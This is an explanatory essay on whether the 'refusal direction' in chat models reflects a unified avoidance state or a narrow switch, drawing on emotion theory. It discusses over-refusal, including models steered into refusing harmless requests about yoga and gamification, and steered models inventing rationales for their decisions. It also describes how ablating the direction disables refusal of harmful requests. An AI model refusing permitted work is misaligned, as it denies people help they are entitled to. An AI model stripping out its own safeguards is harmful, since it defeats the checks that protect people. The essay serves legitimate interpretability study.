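# Does the single refusal direction in language models show a unified avoidance state?

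## What was found about refusal, and what is in dispute

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, refuse some requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced this behaviour in each of 13 openly available chat models to a single direction in the space of the model's internal states, which can be written as a list of numbers. Removing this direction stopped the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

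The dispute is over whether the direction controls something like a state of avoidance, which would show up in much of the model's other behavior, or only the choice between refusing and complying.

### Base models, chat models and refusal

A chat model starts out as a base model, which developers train only to predict what comes next in a text. The model receives the text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. Over trillions of tokens, training adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the real continuation. This training alone does not produce an assistant. A base model that receives a question may well produce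 four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns a base model into a chat model that answers requests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on post-training, distinguishes three methods: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the form of a reply by example; preference tuning, which teaches taste using a learned judge; and reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Developers also use post-training to teach the model which requests to decline, so that it will explain how to bake bread but refuse to help with a bomb.

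It is unsettled how much of refusal first appears during fine-tuning. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post in which Arditi and his co-authors previewed their paper, described refusal as a behaviour that develops exclusively during fine-tuning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Kissane and colleagues, which found that base models already refuse a fair amount, though through a much weaker mechanism. That evidence suggests that post-training strengthens a mechanism already present.

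Most refusals are easy to spot ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), but some replies are hard to classify. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, told their human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for, and as compliance if it tries to meet the user's intent through reasoning or a hypothetical scenario. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four grades (full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance) and merges them into two when the analysis needs a yes or no.

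Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, typically one that resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might lecture a programmer about violence when asked how to kill a process on a computer. Models also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with harm. Joad and colleagues include requests that are too incomplete to answer, requests for things the model cannot do, and questions that treat the model as though it had a body. The 2024 study derived its direction from harmful requests, and "refusal" here usually refers to that direction.

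### Activations and directions

The model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The list starts as a fixed entry for that token, and tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. The differences between lists also carry meaning. In a well-known example that Barolo repeats, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". A direction is a step like this with no fixed length, and some property varies along it.

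The list changes as it passes through the model's layers, of which there may be a dozen or more than a hundred. Each layer computes something from the token and its context and adds the result to a running total, called the residual stream. The list of numbers at any point in the stream is an activation. Because each layer adds to the total rather than replacing it, information accumulates. By the end of a prompt, the activation contains a good deal of information about the whole request, such as its topic, its language and, as it turned out, whether a refusal is coming.

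A refusal direction is easier to picture in two dimensions than in the thousands a model uses. If an activation had only two numbers, each request could be plotted as a dot on graph paper. Suppose the requests a model refuses fall on the right and the ones it answers fall on the left, while a dot's height depends on something unrelated, such as the language of the request. In this toy model, the horizontal direction is a refusal direction. To read it, one looks only at how far left or right a dot lies and ignores its height.

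Ablation removes that part of the activation. A dot that was three squares across and four up moves to zero across and four up, and so does every other dot at that height. The heights don't change, so the model can still tell French from English, but it can no longer use the difference between left and right. Steering adds to the activation instead. While the model is running, a researcher moves a dot from the left, where the harmless requests are, to the right. Every later layer then works from the shifted dot, much as it would from a request that had landed there without steering.

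In a real model, the direction involves thousands of numbers at once, and thousands of other directions are at right angles to it. Removing it therefore leaves nearly everything else in place, which makes the experiment informative. A direction might track refusal without helping to produce it, as a barometer tracks rain, and measuring the model's activity along that direction could not rule this out. If the model stops refusing when the direction is removed and starts refusing when it is added, the direction helps produce refusal.

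The dots on the right of the toy picture are requests that the model refuses, but these requests are also harmful, and they may be alarming or simply about crime. The horizontal axis could measure any of these, and such an experiment doesn't settle which. Arditi and his co-authors used the name "refusal direction" for convenience, and wrote in the forum preview that the direction might really represent "harm" or "danger", or even have no interpretation at all.

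### Two readings of one direction

The first of two rival claims is that the direction controls an *integrated avoidance state*. On this view, the model evaluates a request, and the evaluation triggers a single internal state that coordinates many forms of avoidance and overrides any other active goals. The idea comes from theories of emotion such as that of the psychologist Nico Frijda, who described emotions as kinds of readiness to act that take priority over other activities.

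The rival claim is that the direction is a *narrow output switch*, which only selects between a refusing reply and a complying one. "Switch" here means that the direction affects nothing beyond this choice. Its effect can still be partial, so half-refusals do not count against this reading.

Observing one behavior does not show whether it is part of a unified state. Finding out requires an intervention. A person who smells smoke in a cinema stops following the film, looks for the exits, forgets her dinner plans, and is probably still on edge an hour later. A door that locks when someone uses the wrong card may be connected to an elaborate security system, with cameras and a list of names, but the lock does only one thing. An observer who knew only that the woman left her seat and that the visitor did not get through the door could not tell how different the two cases are. A drug that removed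 the woman's fear would change her attention, plans and movements together, while removing the bolt from the door would let the visitor in and leave the cameras running.

Both readings predict the best-known result of removing the refusal direction, which is that the model stops refusing. On the integrated reading, the direction controls a general avoidance state, and refusing is one form of avoidance. On the narrow reading, it controls only refusal. The two readings differ in what they predict about other behaviour. Suppose researchers let a model leave a conversation (a choice known as bail) or choose between a harmful task and a harmless one. On the integrated reading, a model without the direction should leave less often and be less selective about its tasks. On the narrow reading, these behaviours should stay the same. An intermediate position is also possible, since a direction could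 govern several kinds of cautious reply without controlling anything that would count as a goal.

The phrase "a single direction" makes people think of a unified state because very different requests can trigger refusals that depend on the same direction. Examples include requests for malware, disinformation and somebody's private data. The hypothesis in the forum preview was that many particular harmful requests lead to one internal feature, after which the model writes in a sort of "should refuse" mode. The preview compared this to what researchers at the AI company Anthropic had called a high-level action feature, meaning one that sets off behaviour lasting over many tokens. Such a mode sounds like a state because it lasts and many different causes can trigger it.

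When researchers added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B and asked why gamification is important in education, the model replied that gamification was inappropriate, potentially addictive and harmful to individuals. This suggests that the model treated an innocent topic as dangerous, which would fit a unified avoidance state. But the direction could have produced the same reply by changing only its opening, because a language model that has begun a refusal will continue it in the usual way, and refusals usually give reasons. This second explanation is hard to rule out from the text alone.

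Some work on post-training supports the integrated reading better than these anecdotes do. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested whether a preference for harmless over harmful tasks affects what a model predicts the *user* will write. It should not if the assistant is only a character that the model plays on its own turns. Nguyen found that the preference does affect these predictions, and that it is small or close to zero in base models, emerges in post-training across several model families, and grows with scale. A preference that shapes predictions about another speaker is more than a rule about the assistant's replies. However, this bears on the refusal direction only if that direction carries the preference, and a model could quite possibly contain both a broad preference and a separate, narrow switch for refusal.

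The single direction may also be evidence against a unified avoidance state. Removing it removes refusal, which suggests a narrow component with one job. A study of a related kind of refusal supports this reading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines how a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, declines questions whose answers it doesn't know. The words that the relevant direction makes more likely are those that begin refusals. The paper concludes that the direction is a late commitment to an opening phrase and does not represent general self-knowledge. This is close to a pure case of a narrow output switch. However, the result comes from one small model, and the paper did not test whether this direction is the same as the one for refusing harmful requests.

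If most properties that a model represents have a direction, then finding one for refusal is weak evidence that refusal is a unified state, and equally weak evidence that it is a simple part. The supervisor of the 2024 project later commented under the forum post that the paper had not seemed a big deal, because it was already standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. Earlier researchers had already removed the linear trace of parts of speech from a model, and the difference between nouns and verbs is not a mood. Whether refusal is a unified state or a simple part depends on how much else changes when its direction is changed.

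Other findings also qualify the claim that refusal has a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work that found families of directions that can each control refusal, and a separate direction for harmfulness. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the harmfulness direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering with any of them acted like a single shared control. These findings complicate both readings, because several directions could be parts of one coordinated state or separate routes to the same reply.

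These findings don't settle whether models feel anything. The claim that a model has an integrated avoidance state is about how the model is organised, including what triggers the state, what it coordinates and what it overrides. A system could have such a state without experiencing anything. Finding that the refusal direction is a narrow switch wouldn't show that a model feels nothing either, since it is only one direction among thousands. People who think that feelings consist in functional organisation would find an integrated state more interesting than others would, but they too would want to know much more about the model than how it refuses.

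## What action-readiness theories require of an avoidance state

Studying faces led Nico Frijda to think of emotions as kinds of readiness to act. Around 1948 he filmed a fellow student while he gave her strawberries, paid her compliments or set off a firecracker, and asked other people what they thought she had experienced. He told Scarantino (2014), in the interview *Nico Frijda*, that they hardly ever named an emotion and instead described her as pulling back or as interested in what she saw. Frijda concluded that a face shows how someone relates to a thing, such as by opening up to it or withdrawing from it. He came to regard feelings as largely the conscious reflection of this readiness, so his theory can apply to creatures whose feelings nobody can check.

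### Appraisal, readiness and control precedence

*Impulsive action* (Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld, 2014) describes a sequence that starts with an appraisal. In a fraction of a second, a person takes an event as good or bad for something they care about. Frijda called the things a person cares about concerns, and they include survival, self-esteem and knowing the truth. An event produces emotion only if it affects a concern. When it does, the appraisal brings about a state of action readiness, in which the person is prepared to change their relation to the event. The person may then act or hold the action back.

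Action readiness has an aim but no fixed movement. Someone who is afraid wants to be further from the danger, and may run, hide behind a barrier or throw an obstacle in its way, depending on the surroundings. Frijda and his co-authors explain purposeful but unplanned actions this way. The purpose comes with the appraisal, and the person remains aware of the danger, which guides the action until it is over.

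People are ready to do many things that have nothing to do with emotion, such as Scarantino's own tendency to order spicy food in Thai restaurants, which he mentions in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*. For Frijda, a readiness becomes emotional when it has control precedence, which Scarantino breaks down into four features. The state tends to interrupt whatever else is going on. It involves an active search for ways to reach its end. It prepares mind and body for the action and keeps other goals from taking control. Once the action has begun, it tends to continue despite interruptions, as when someone keeps making reproaches after the other side has apologised.

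Control precedence comes in degrees. Frijda and colleagues report that when people rate its features for a remembered emotional episode, the summed ratings correlate with the intensity they report. One state can also inhibit another. Fear of retaliation restrains anger, and an animal both attracted to and repelled by a place may stop halfway there. A state can therefore lose to another goal and still count as avoidance, as long as it competes with that goal for control of behavior. If a user talks a chat model out of a refusal, that alone does not refute the integrated reading.

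### Emotions as control systems

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino accepts most of this but places the emotion one step earlier. In *The Emotions* (1986), Frijda identifies the emotion with the readiness itself, whereas Scarantino identifies it with the mechanism that produces the readiness when triggered by an appraisal. This mechanism is a control system for action that gives one goal priority over others and leaves the choice of means open. Natural or cultural selection produced it in response to a recurring kind of problem. Fear deals with danger, for example, and guilt with the damage that harming someone does to a close relationship.

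According to Scarantino, a problem calls for such a mechanism only if it recurs in a recognisable form, solving it takes several response systems working together, no single coordinated response works in all circumstances, and failure has serious consequences. Harmful requests to a chat model meet some of these conditions. They recur, and developers train models to handle them because mistakes have serious consequences. But in an ordinary chat, declining works nearly every time, so training for that setting alone is unlikely to produce anything like fear.

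This is a reason to expect a narrow switch before looking at any experiment, but only a modest one, because a model learns many things from human writing that its post-training never required. The reason is weaker for a model that works as an agent, browsing websites and running programs, because such a model has many ways to avoid harm and must choose among them.

The two theories also differ over what the refusal direction could be. How far an activation lies along the direction changes from one request to the next, as Frijda's readiness would, while the parameters that produce the activation stay fixed, like Scarantino's mechanism. Ablating the direction while the model runs therefore leaves the earlier parts of the mechanism in place, but interferes with the readiness if the direction carries it.

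### Reflexes, habits and rules

Frijda contrasted action readiness with reflexes. A reflex runs as soon as its stimulus appears, whereas readiness exists only where something can still block the action. The 2014 paper separates impulsive action from two further things, deliberate planning and overlearned habit. The boundary with habit matters most for a chat model, and Moors, Boddez and De Houwer, in *The power of goal-directed processes*, draw it most exactly. They write a stimulus-driven process as

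S → [S–R] → R

and a goal-directed process, in its simplest form, as

S → [S:R–Oᵛ] → [R] → R

S is a stimulus, R is a response and Oᵛ is an outcome the agent values. Square brackets enclose what the agent represents internally. In the stimulus-driven case, the agent has only a link from stimulus to response. In the goal-directed case, it also represents what the response will achieve, how likely that is and how much it matters. If the outcome loses its value, goal-directed behaviour should change, but a stimulus-driven response should continue.

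A startle blink is stimulus-driven. The link between a loud bang and the startle is innate, and the eyelids close the same way whether the bang came from a gun or a balloon. The blink is over almost at once. The bang may also frighten the person, but the fear is a separate response that depends on what the person takes the bang to be, and it can last much longer.

A habit has the same form but develops differently. The person repeats a response that keeps bringing the same outcome, until the response no longer depends on representing that outcome. Moors and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes her usual route to work although road works have blocked it for several days. She has nothing against the other route, and presumably turns round without a struggle once she remembers. However, behaviour alone can be misleading about whether an action is habitual. Someone who sets out for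 the shops and ends up at work may be following a habit, or getting into the car may have activated the goal of being at work.

When someone flees a fire, their movements vary while their aim stays the same. A woman on the third floor tries the stairs, meets smoke, goes back, shuts the door behind her and shouts from the window, though nobody trained her in that sequence. Frijda and colleagues hold that an observer infers a motive by seeing a variety of actions that would all have the same effect.

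A clerk who rejects unsigned application forms is a harder case, and more like a chat model. His rejections are not reflexes, since he has to read each form and may notice that a signature is forged. They aren't flight either, since he is not trying to get away from unsigned forms and would accept them if the rule changed. Moors and her co-authors discuss a similar case, the implementation intention, which is a decision to do a particular thing when a particular cue appears, such as leaving a party at midnight. It has the form of a stimulus–response link, but several findings suggest that it works only while the person still holds the intention. The clerk's rejections likewise depend on his wanting to do his job. So even if a model's refusals are too intelligent to be reflexes, they might be like the clerk's rejections rather than like fear.

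A trained refusal could be a habit or an action that comes from a state of action readiness. Post-training rewards the same kind of reply to the same kind of request many times, which is roughly how habits form. But a learned response isn't necessarily a habit. Frijda and colleagues count a skilled badminton player's return of a well-disguised drop shot as an impulsive action, although the skill took practice. A frightened person who phones the emergency services is also using something learned. The distinction depends on whether the learned response is one of several means to an end or the only response the trigger produces.

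### Five tests

Each of the following tests covers one part of the theory. In each, researchers can remove or add the refusal direction in a chat model and observe what changes.

*Appraisal.* An avoidance state should depend on what a request means. Rewording the request should make little difference, and a change in circumstances that makes it harmless should weaken the state. This test can more easily count against the integrated reading than for it. A direction that only tracked alarming words would look like a reflex, but one that tracked meaning could still be a narrow switch at the end of a careful evaluation, like the clerk's rejection.

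A model could also recognise harm in one place and prepare to refuse in another without counting against the integrated reading, because Frijda treats appraisal and readiness as separate steps. Scarantino's version is more vulnerable to such a finding, because he holds that fear represents two things at once, that something is dangerous and that one should avoid it. He reports an objection from the philosopher Bauer, who argues that in complex creatures these are two representations working together.

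Every refusal overrides the goal of answering the request, so a refusal is no evidence of control precedence, the priority that an avoidance state takes over other goals. A better test is to give the model another task, such as sorting a folder of documents by date, where one document is a plan to poison somebody. If the refusal direction is part of a unified avoidance state, the model should tend to stop or change what it is doing, and should do so less when the direction is removed. A direction that only switches refusal on or off would affect the sorting only if the model had to decide whether to refuse the task.

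Emotions persist after their triggers are gone, and researchers can measure this in animals by removing the stimulus and observing what continues. In a chat model the stimulus is hard to remove, because the harmful request stays in the conversation and the model can draw on it for every token it writes. If its replies are still guarded three turns later, the model may be reacting again to the request or to its own earlier refusal. Researchers could instead add the refusal direction to the model's activations during a harmless conversation, stop adding it, and compare the replies that follow with those from a model that received exactly the same text but no steering. Only a difference in the replies would show that a state had persisted.

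The effect should also fade. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) describe emotions as lasting longer than reflexes, being more bounded than moods, and fading once the situation resolves. A model that became permanently wary would not fit that description.

One test, drawn from the example of the woman in the fire, is whether the direction affects different actions that serve the same end. A model can avoid harm by refusing, bailing, choosing a harmless task over a harmful one, or warning somebody. On the integrated reading, the direction should affect all of these. Different phrasings of a refusal count as one action. Researchers should fix the list of actions before testing, because otherwise almost any cautious reply could count as avoidance.

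*Attention and planning.* The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross set the strictest requirement. Fear narrows attention to the threat and speeds up decisions about it, and they regard these changes as part of the emotion. They require a sustained reorganisation of a model's processing across several systems, not just a shift in the probability of the next token. They doubt that current models can show this, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure.

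That doubt seems too strong in the case of attention. The model's structure is fixed, but at each step it computes from its current activations how much to draw on each earlier token. An internal state could therefore make it draw more on the threatening part of a prompt. Speed is a harder case because a model usually does about the same amount of computation for each token, but a model that writes out its reasoning before answering can vary how long it reasons. Researchers should look for such changes before any refusal begins, because the opening words of a refusal could by themselves lead the model to write about danger.

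| Test | Prediction if the direction controls an integrated avoidance state | Prediction if it is a narrow output switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appraisal | Activity along the direction follows what a request means, across wordings and circumstances | It may do the same, or may follow surface cues |
| Priority | Adding the direction makes the model interrupt unrelated tasks; removing it makes the model less likely to break off when it meets harm | Only the choice between refusing and complying changes |
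| Persistence | Guarded behaviour continues after steering stops, beyond what the text explains, and then fades | No after-effect beyond what the text explains |
| Different actions for one end | Refusing, bailing, warning and choosing harmless tasks rise and fall together | Refusing changes and the others stay the same |
| Attention and planning | The model draws on different parts of the prompt and plans around the harm | Its reading and plans stay the same until the reply begins |

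The predictions are about how often behaviours occur over many trials. Fear makes running more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a model's single failure to avoid something is weak evidence against an avoidance state. A direction that affected refusals and warnings, but not whether the model bails or which tasks it chooses, would be an intermediate case.

### Is action readiness too cheap?

A simple program can learn by reward and punishment to cross a grid without stepping on one square. It evaluates the square as bad and is set to move away from it. One objection is that if this counts as action readiness, almost anything that learns has it, and finding it in a chat model would be unsurprising. Scarantino recounts that Duffy raised a similar objection in 1948 to Leeper's account of emotions as motives, having found no definition that separated emotional processes from other motives.

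The usual reply is that an avoidance state also needs control precedence, meaning that it takes priority over other goals. The grid program has only one goal, so its avoidance can't do this. But simple systems can also prioritize. Herbert Simon argued in 1967 that a creature with many goals needs an interrupt system, which detects urgent needs and suspends whatever is in progress. He added that any information-processing system could have one, including a computer. An ordinary computer suspends a running program when somebody presses a key, and we wouldn't call that fear.

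So passing a single test is weak evidence, and the case for an integrated state depends on one direction passing several tests together. Even then, the state might not be an emotion. Hunger, for example, has an aim, takes priority over other things and directs attention, but psychologists disagree about whether to class it with fear as an emotion. The hypothesis about the refusal direction doesn't depend on settling that disagreement, because it requires only an integrated avoidance state.

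Vague descriptions can also make an action-readiness theory too easy to confirm. Anger sometimes leads people to attack and sometimes to keep away, and a theorist can cover both by redefining anger as a tendency to relate negatively to obstacles. The psychologist Agnes Moors has objected that such a tendency hardly predicts anything. An "avoidance state" in a chat model would have the same problem if it covered every reply short of enthusiastic help.

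### Are ordinary goals enough?

Moors's own theory is a more serious rival because it has no special emotional mechanism. In Moors (2022), *Response Evaluation Theories*, so-called emotional behaviour comes from a goal-directed cycle. The cycle starts when a person detects a discrepancy between the present situation and a goal, which activates a further goal of reducing the discrepancy. The person may act, switch to a different goal or reinterpret the situation. If acting seems best, the action with the highest expected value becomes an action tendency. The result feeds into the next cycle. Fleeing a fire and catching a train would then involve the same kind of process, though far more is at stake in the fire.

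Emotional behaviour often seems too fast and too foolish to result from weighing outcomes. Moors and colleagues argue that this weighing can be automatic, especially when there are few options. *Labels, Rationality, and the Chemistry of the Mind* recounts Moors's suggestion that people have several goals at once, so behaviour that seems foolish for one goal may serve another. Someone who picks a fight with a partner may damage the relationship but defend their own status, which may matter more at that moment.

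*The role of stimulus-driven versus goal-directed processes in fight and flight tendencies* provides some experimental support. The experiment used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how prepared people were to make a movement, which is close to measuring action readiness directly. People tended to fight or flee depending on which would bring the better outcome, and to stay passive when neither would help. The measurements suggested that weighing these outcomes had produced a tendency to act as early as 450 milliseconds after the stimulus. The researchers call this timing tentative, and it depends on an assumption about which hand people naturally use for each response.

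Moors defended the theory again in *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026). *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026), a reply in the same issue of *Emotion Review*, opposes her view that high-value goals explain everything worth explaining about emotional behaviour. Another critic, in *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion*, agrees that emotional episodes involve decisions but thinks the theory has trouble with extreme emotions. This critic also argues that recalcitrant emotions, such as the fear of flying in someone convinced that flying is safe, call for two kinds of mechanism.

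This dispute matters less for the refusal direction than one might expect. Suppose the direction represented how much a model values avoiding harm, and this value influenced many separate decisions. Removing the direction would then weaken harm avoidance in refusal, bailing and task choice together, as the integrated reading predicts. Moors would call this a goal and Frijda would call it a state of readiness, but neither would call it a narrow output switch. If the model instead weighed harm separately for each decision, it could be cautious in all of them without any single direction controlling that caution.

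Moors's theory suggests a further check, changing what refusal would achieve. If a model learns that refusing will lead to more harm than answering, goal-directed avoidance should weaken but a habit should not. Continued refusal would be hard to interpret, though, because control precedence also makes people continue an action after it has stopped being useful.

### Emotions that produce no action

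Frijda widened his notion of readiness to deal with emotions that lead to no obvious action, such as fear during a horror film or admiration of a sunset. Critics have since cited such cases to conclude that theories like his cover only some emotions. His notion, however, includes readiness for mental acts, as when a regretful person keeps imagining what might have happened, and states in which the inclination to act disappears, as in sadness. A state of readiness may also show only in a frown or a slight backward tilt of the head.

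This reply makes the theory harder to test. If acting and not acting can both express an avoidance state, then a model that readily complies might have one too. Measuring its activations would not settle the question, because partial activation along the refusal direction could be either readiness held in check or a narrow switch that has not quite reached its threshold. To tell these apart, researchers would need to find some other effect of the partial activation while the model is still complying, such as a change in what it attends to or how it plans.

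Goldenberg and Gross suspect that a consistent internal representation of fear in a language model is a learned concept of fear rather than a state of fear, because human emotions don't show that consistency in the brain. A meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no brain regions consistently and specifically tied to particular emotions, and later work found that the patterns vary between people and between instances of the same emotion. By the same reasoning, a direction that works the same way for every harmful request looks less like an emotion.

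Frijda and Scarantino expect what people do in an emotion to vary, and one state of action readiness can lead to many different actions. But neither shows that this readiness must look the same in the brain each time. Their theories are therefore compatible with a single refusal direction but don't predict one.

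## The experiment that removed and added the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues first tried to find the circuit behind refusal, meaning the parts of the network that work together to produce it. They weren't looking for a state of avoidance. They found a rough outline of the circuit but learned little from it. In a later comment on the forum preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the project's supervisor recalled that the direction was a fallback idea that came out of one team member's partial results.

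The direction shows that, at some point between a request and a refusal, the outcome depends on one quantity that researchers can change. It doesn't show how a model gets from the words of the request to the refusal, as a circuit would. The preview reports only a partial understanding of how a model computes this quantity from a harmful request and how it turns the quantity into the words of a refusal.

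The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The researchers studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from published safety datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and recorded each model's activations as it processed them. They then tested the resulting direction on 100 other harmful requests, in ten categories that include disinformation, fraud and physical harm, and on 100 other harmless requests.

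### The arithmetic

Let μ be the average of a model's activations over the harmful requests, and ν the average over the harmless ones. The direction is the difference between them:

r = μ − ν

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which points the same way and has a length of 1. To add the direction to an activation x, researchers compute

x′ = x + r

and to remove it they compute

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

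The dot product r̂ · x multiplies the matching numbers in r̂ and x and sums the results. It measures how far x lies along the direction, and removal subtracts that much. The size of the shift from removal therefore depends on the activation, and is zero for one that had nothing along the direction, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that four requests produce the activations in the second column of this table.

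| Request | Activation | After adding r | After removing r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, in English | (1, 7) | (5, 10) | (−3, 4) |
| Harmful, in French | (−2, 11) | (2, 14) | (−6, 8) |
| Harmless, in English | (−3, 4) | (1, 7) | (−3, 4) |
| Harmless, in French | (−6, 8) | (−2, 11) | (−6, 8) |

The harmful requests average (−0.5, 9) and the harmless ones average (−4.5, 6), so r is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). For the harmful English request, r̂ · x is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.8, 0.6), or (4, 3), from x leaves (−3, 4).

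That is also the activation of the harmless English request, so nothing later in this toy model could treat the two requests differently. The two French requests also end up with the same activation as each other, but it differs from the English one, so the model can still tell the languages apart. Adding r to a harmless request's activation gives exactly the original activation of the harmful request in the same language.

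In a real model, two requests also differ in topic, length and much else, so removing the direction doesn't make their activations identical. It does make the two groups' average activations equal at the point where the researchers computed the direction, because those averages differed there by exactly r.

### What the difference might contain

The toy example separates harm from language only because each group has one request in each language. With just the harmful French request and the harmless English one, the difference would be (1, 7). That would combine the effects of harm and language, and you couldn't tell this from the result alone.

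The real experiment mixes refusal with harmfulness in this way, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. In the paper, Arditi and colleagues therefore repeat the caveat from their preview that the direction might represent harm or danger.

One of their own findings makes harm a reasonable guess. They looked at the base models from which developers had made some of the chat models, and found that harmful and harmless requests already separated along the chat model's refusal direction. A system that only predicts text has good reason to register that a passage is about making a bomb, since this affects which words come next. But base models also refuse some harmful requests, so the direction could still have had something to do with refusing before post-training. (Later researchers extracted a separate direction for harmfulness.)

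This uncertainty matters for the choice between the two readings. If the direction represents harm, removing it interferes with the model's appraisal of a request and not with any readiness to avoid it. Similarly, someone who can't smell smoke in a burning cinema won't leave, warn her neighbours or look for the exits. All these behaviours disappear together, as the integrated reading predicts, although her capacity for fear is undamaged. So even if removing the direction had a broad effect, researchers would still need to check whether the model recognised the harm it no longer avoided.

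### What changed and what stayed the same

Across the 13 models, removing the direction stopped refusals and adding it caused them, and the two results support each other. Removal alone might have stopped refusals by damaging the model, and addition alone might have forced refusals that the model normally produces by some other route. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats both effects as a requirement for any direction that reliably mediates a behaviour. Neuroscientists look for similar evidence when they call a group of brain cells necessary and sufficient for an animal's behaviour.

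The measure of refusal was crude. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". This misclassifies replies that apologise and then help, as well as replies that decline in unusual words. A model that wrote nonsense, such as the same word over and over, would also count as having stopped refusing.

To deal with this, the researchers also used a model called Llama Guard 2 to classify the replies to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. More of the replies were unsafe with the direction removed, so the models had not merely stopped apologizing or started producing nonsense. But a safe reply is not always a refusal, since the model may have tried to help and done so badly.

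Neither measure can detect much that falls between refusing and complying. A moderately strong avoidance state might show as hesitation, a warning halfway through or a suggestion to try something else. Under the phrase list, a model that apologized but still gave the requested list of books would count the same as one that gave nothing. The experiment could therefore have produced several forms of avoidance that neither measure identified.

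The researchers also asked the altered models to write the usual refusal phrases, and the models still could. So removing the direction changed whether the models refused, rather than just preventing them from writing those phrases.

When asked what they would do with a harmful request, the altered models also still said they would reject it, though the reasons they gave were incoherent. This fits the narrow reading fairly well, because we might expect a change in a general state of avoidance to affect how a model describes its own conduct. But chat models learn from text how to describe themselves, so their descriptions could stay the same after almost any change in their behaviour.

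The altered models kept most of their other abilities. Their scores barely changed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But they did consistently, though only slightly, worse on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with popular falsehoods.

TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics chat models refuse to write about. But a question about whether a conspiracy theory is true doesn't call for a refusal, so if the refusal direction only controlled whether a model refuses or complies, it should not affect the answer. One explanation is that the direction also helped the models avoid certain false statements. This would extend its role modestly beyond refusal, but that role would still be much narrower than coordinating many kinds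 of avoidance.

Some refusals may not depend on the direction. Removing it was much less effective at stopping refusals when the Llama 2 models had their standard system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, which tells them to avoid harmful content. The Qwen models' standard prompt, which is short and general, had no comparable effect.

Perhaps a model can follow an instruction to avoid harm the same way it follows an instruction to answer in French. Refusal would then have at least two sources: a trained tendency that depends on the direction, and ordinary instruction-following, which depends on it less. This would count against a strict version of the narrow reading, in which all refusals pass through one final switch. It would also be a problem for the view that refusal expresses a single state.

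### The refusal to describe yoga

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked a model to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. The model listed them without steering, but when the researchers added the refusal direction, it declined and gave a reason, as though yoga were risky.

As with the reply about gamification, the steering may have changed the model's evaluation of yoga, or it may have changed only the opening words, after which the model produced a reason by ordinary text prediction.

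The other induced refusals don't settle the question. In the preview, a steered model refused to list five books about machine learning because machine learning "can be used for malicious purposes". That reason mentions the subject of the request, but one could say the same about chemistry or printing. Some of the refusals in the paper's appendix give stock reasons that would suit almost any request, as one would expect if the model were repeating a standard refusal.

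Other experiments suggest that steering can change more than how a response begins. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. They found a direction for the decision to use a software tool, and steered models both toward and away from using one. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward using the tool, it reasoned that the user wanted a song, that its tool was for volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

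Steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the set of tasks. When a decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new decision and rarely contained objections to it. As a control, the models were also steered along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, which changed no decisions.

The models gave these reasons before acting, so they weren't continuing text that had already committed them to the action. Changing one decision variable had led them to produce a rationale. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes something similar in models that researchers steered towards a wrong answer. Some invented support for that answer, and others gave it even though it didn't follow from their reasoning.

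The steered model may have looked for something wrong with yoga. That wouldn't favour an integrated avoidance state, because the same thing happens with a decision about a volume control, which involves no danger to avoid. Models seem to produce reasons for whatever they are about to do. The yoga reply would support an avoidance state only if steering along the refusal direction produced alarm that other kinds of steering and ordinary refusals did not.

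Researchers could give an unsteered model the opening words of the steered refusal and let it continue. If it gave the same reason for avoiding yoga, the steering would have affected only the opening. They could also ask the steered model a question that doesn't invite a refusal, such as whether yoga or rock climbing causes more injuries. If steering had made the model represent yoga as dangerous, its answer should differ from the unsteered model's.

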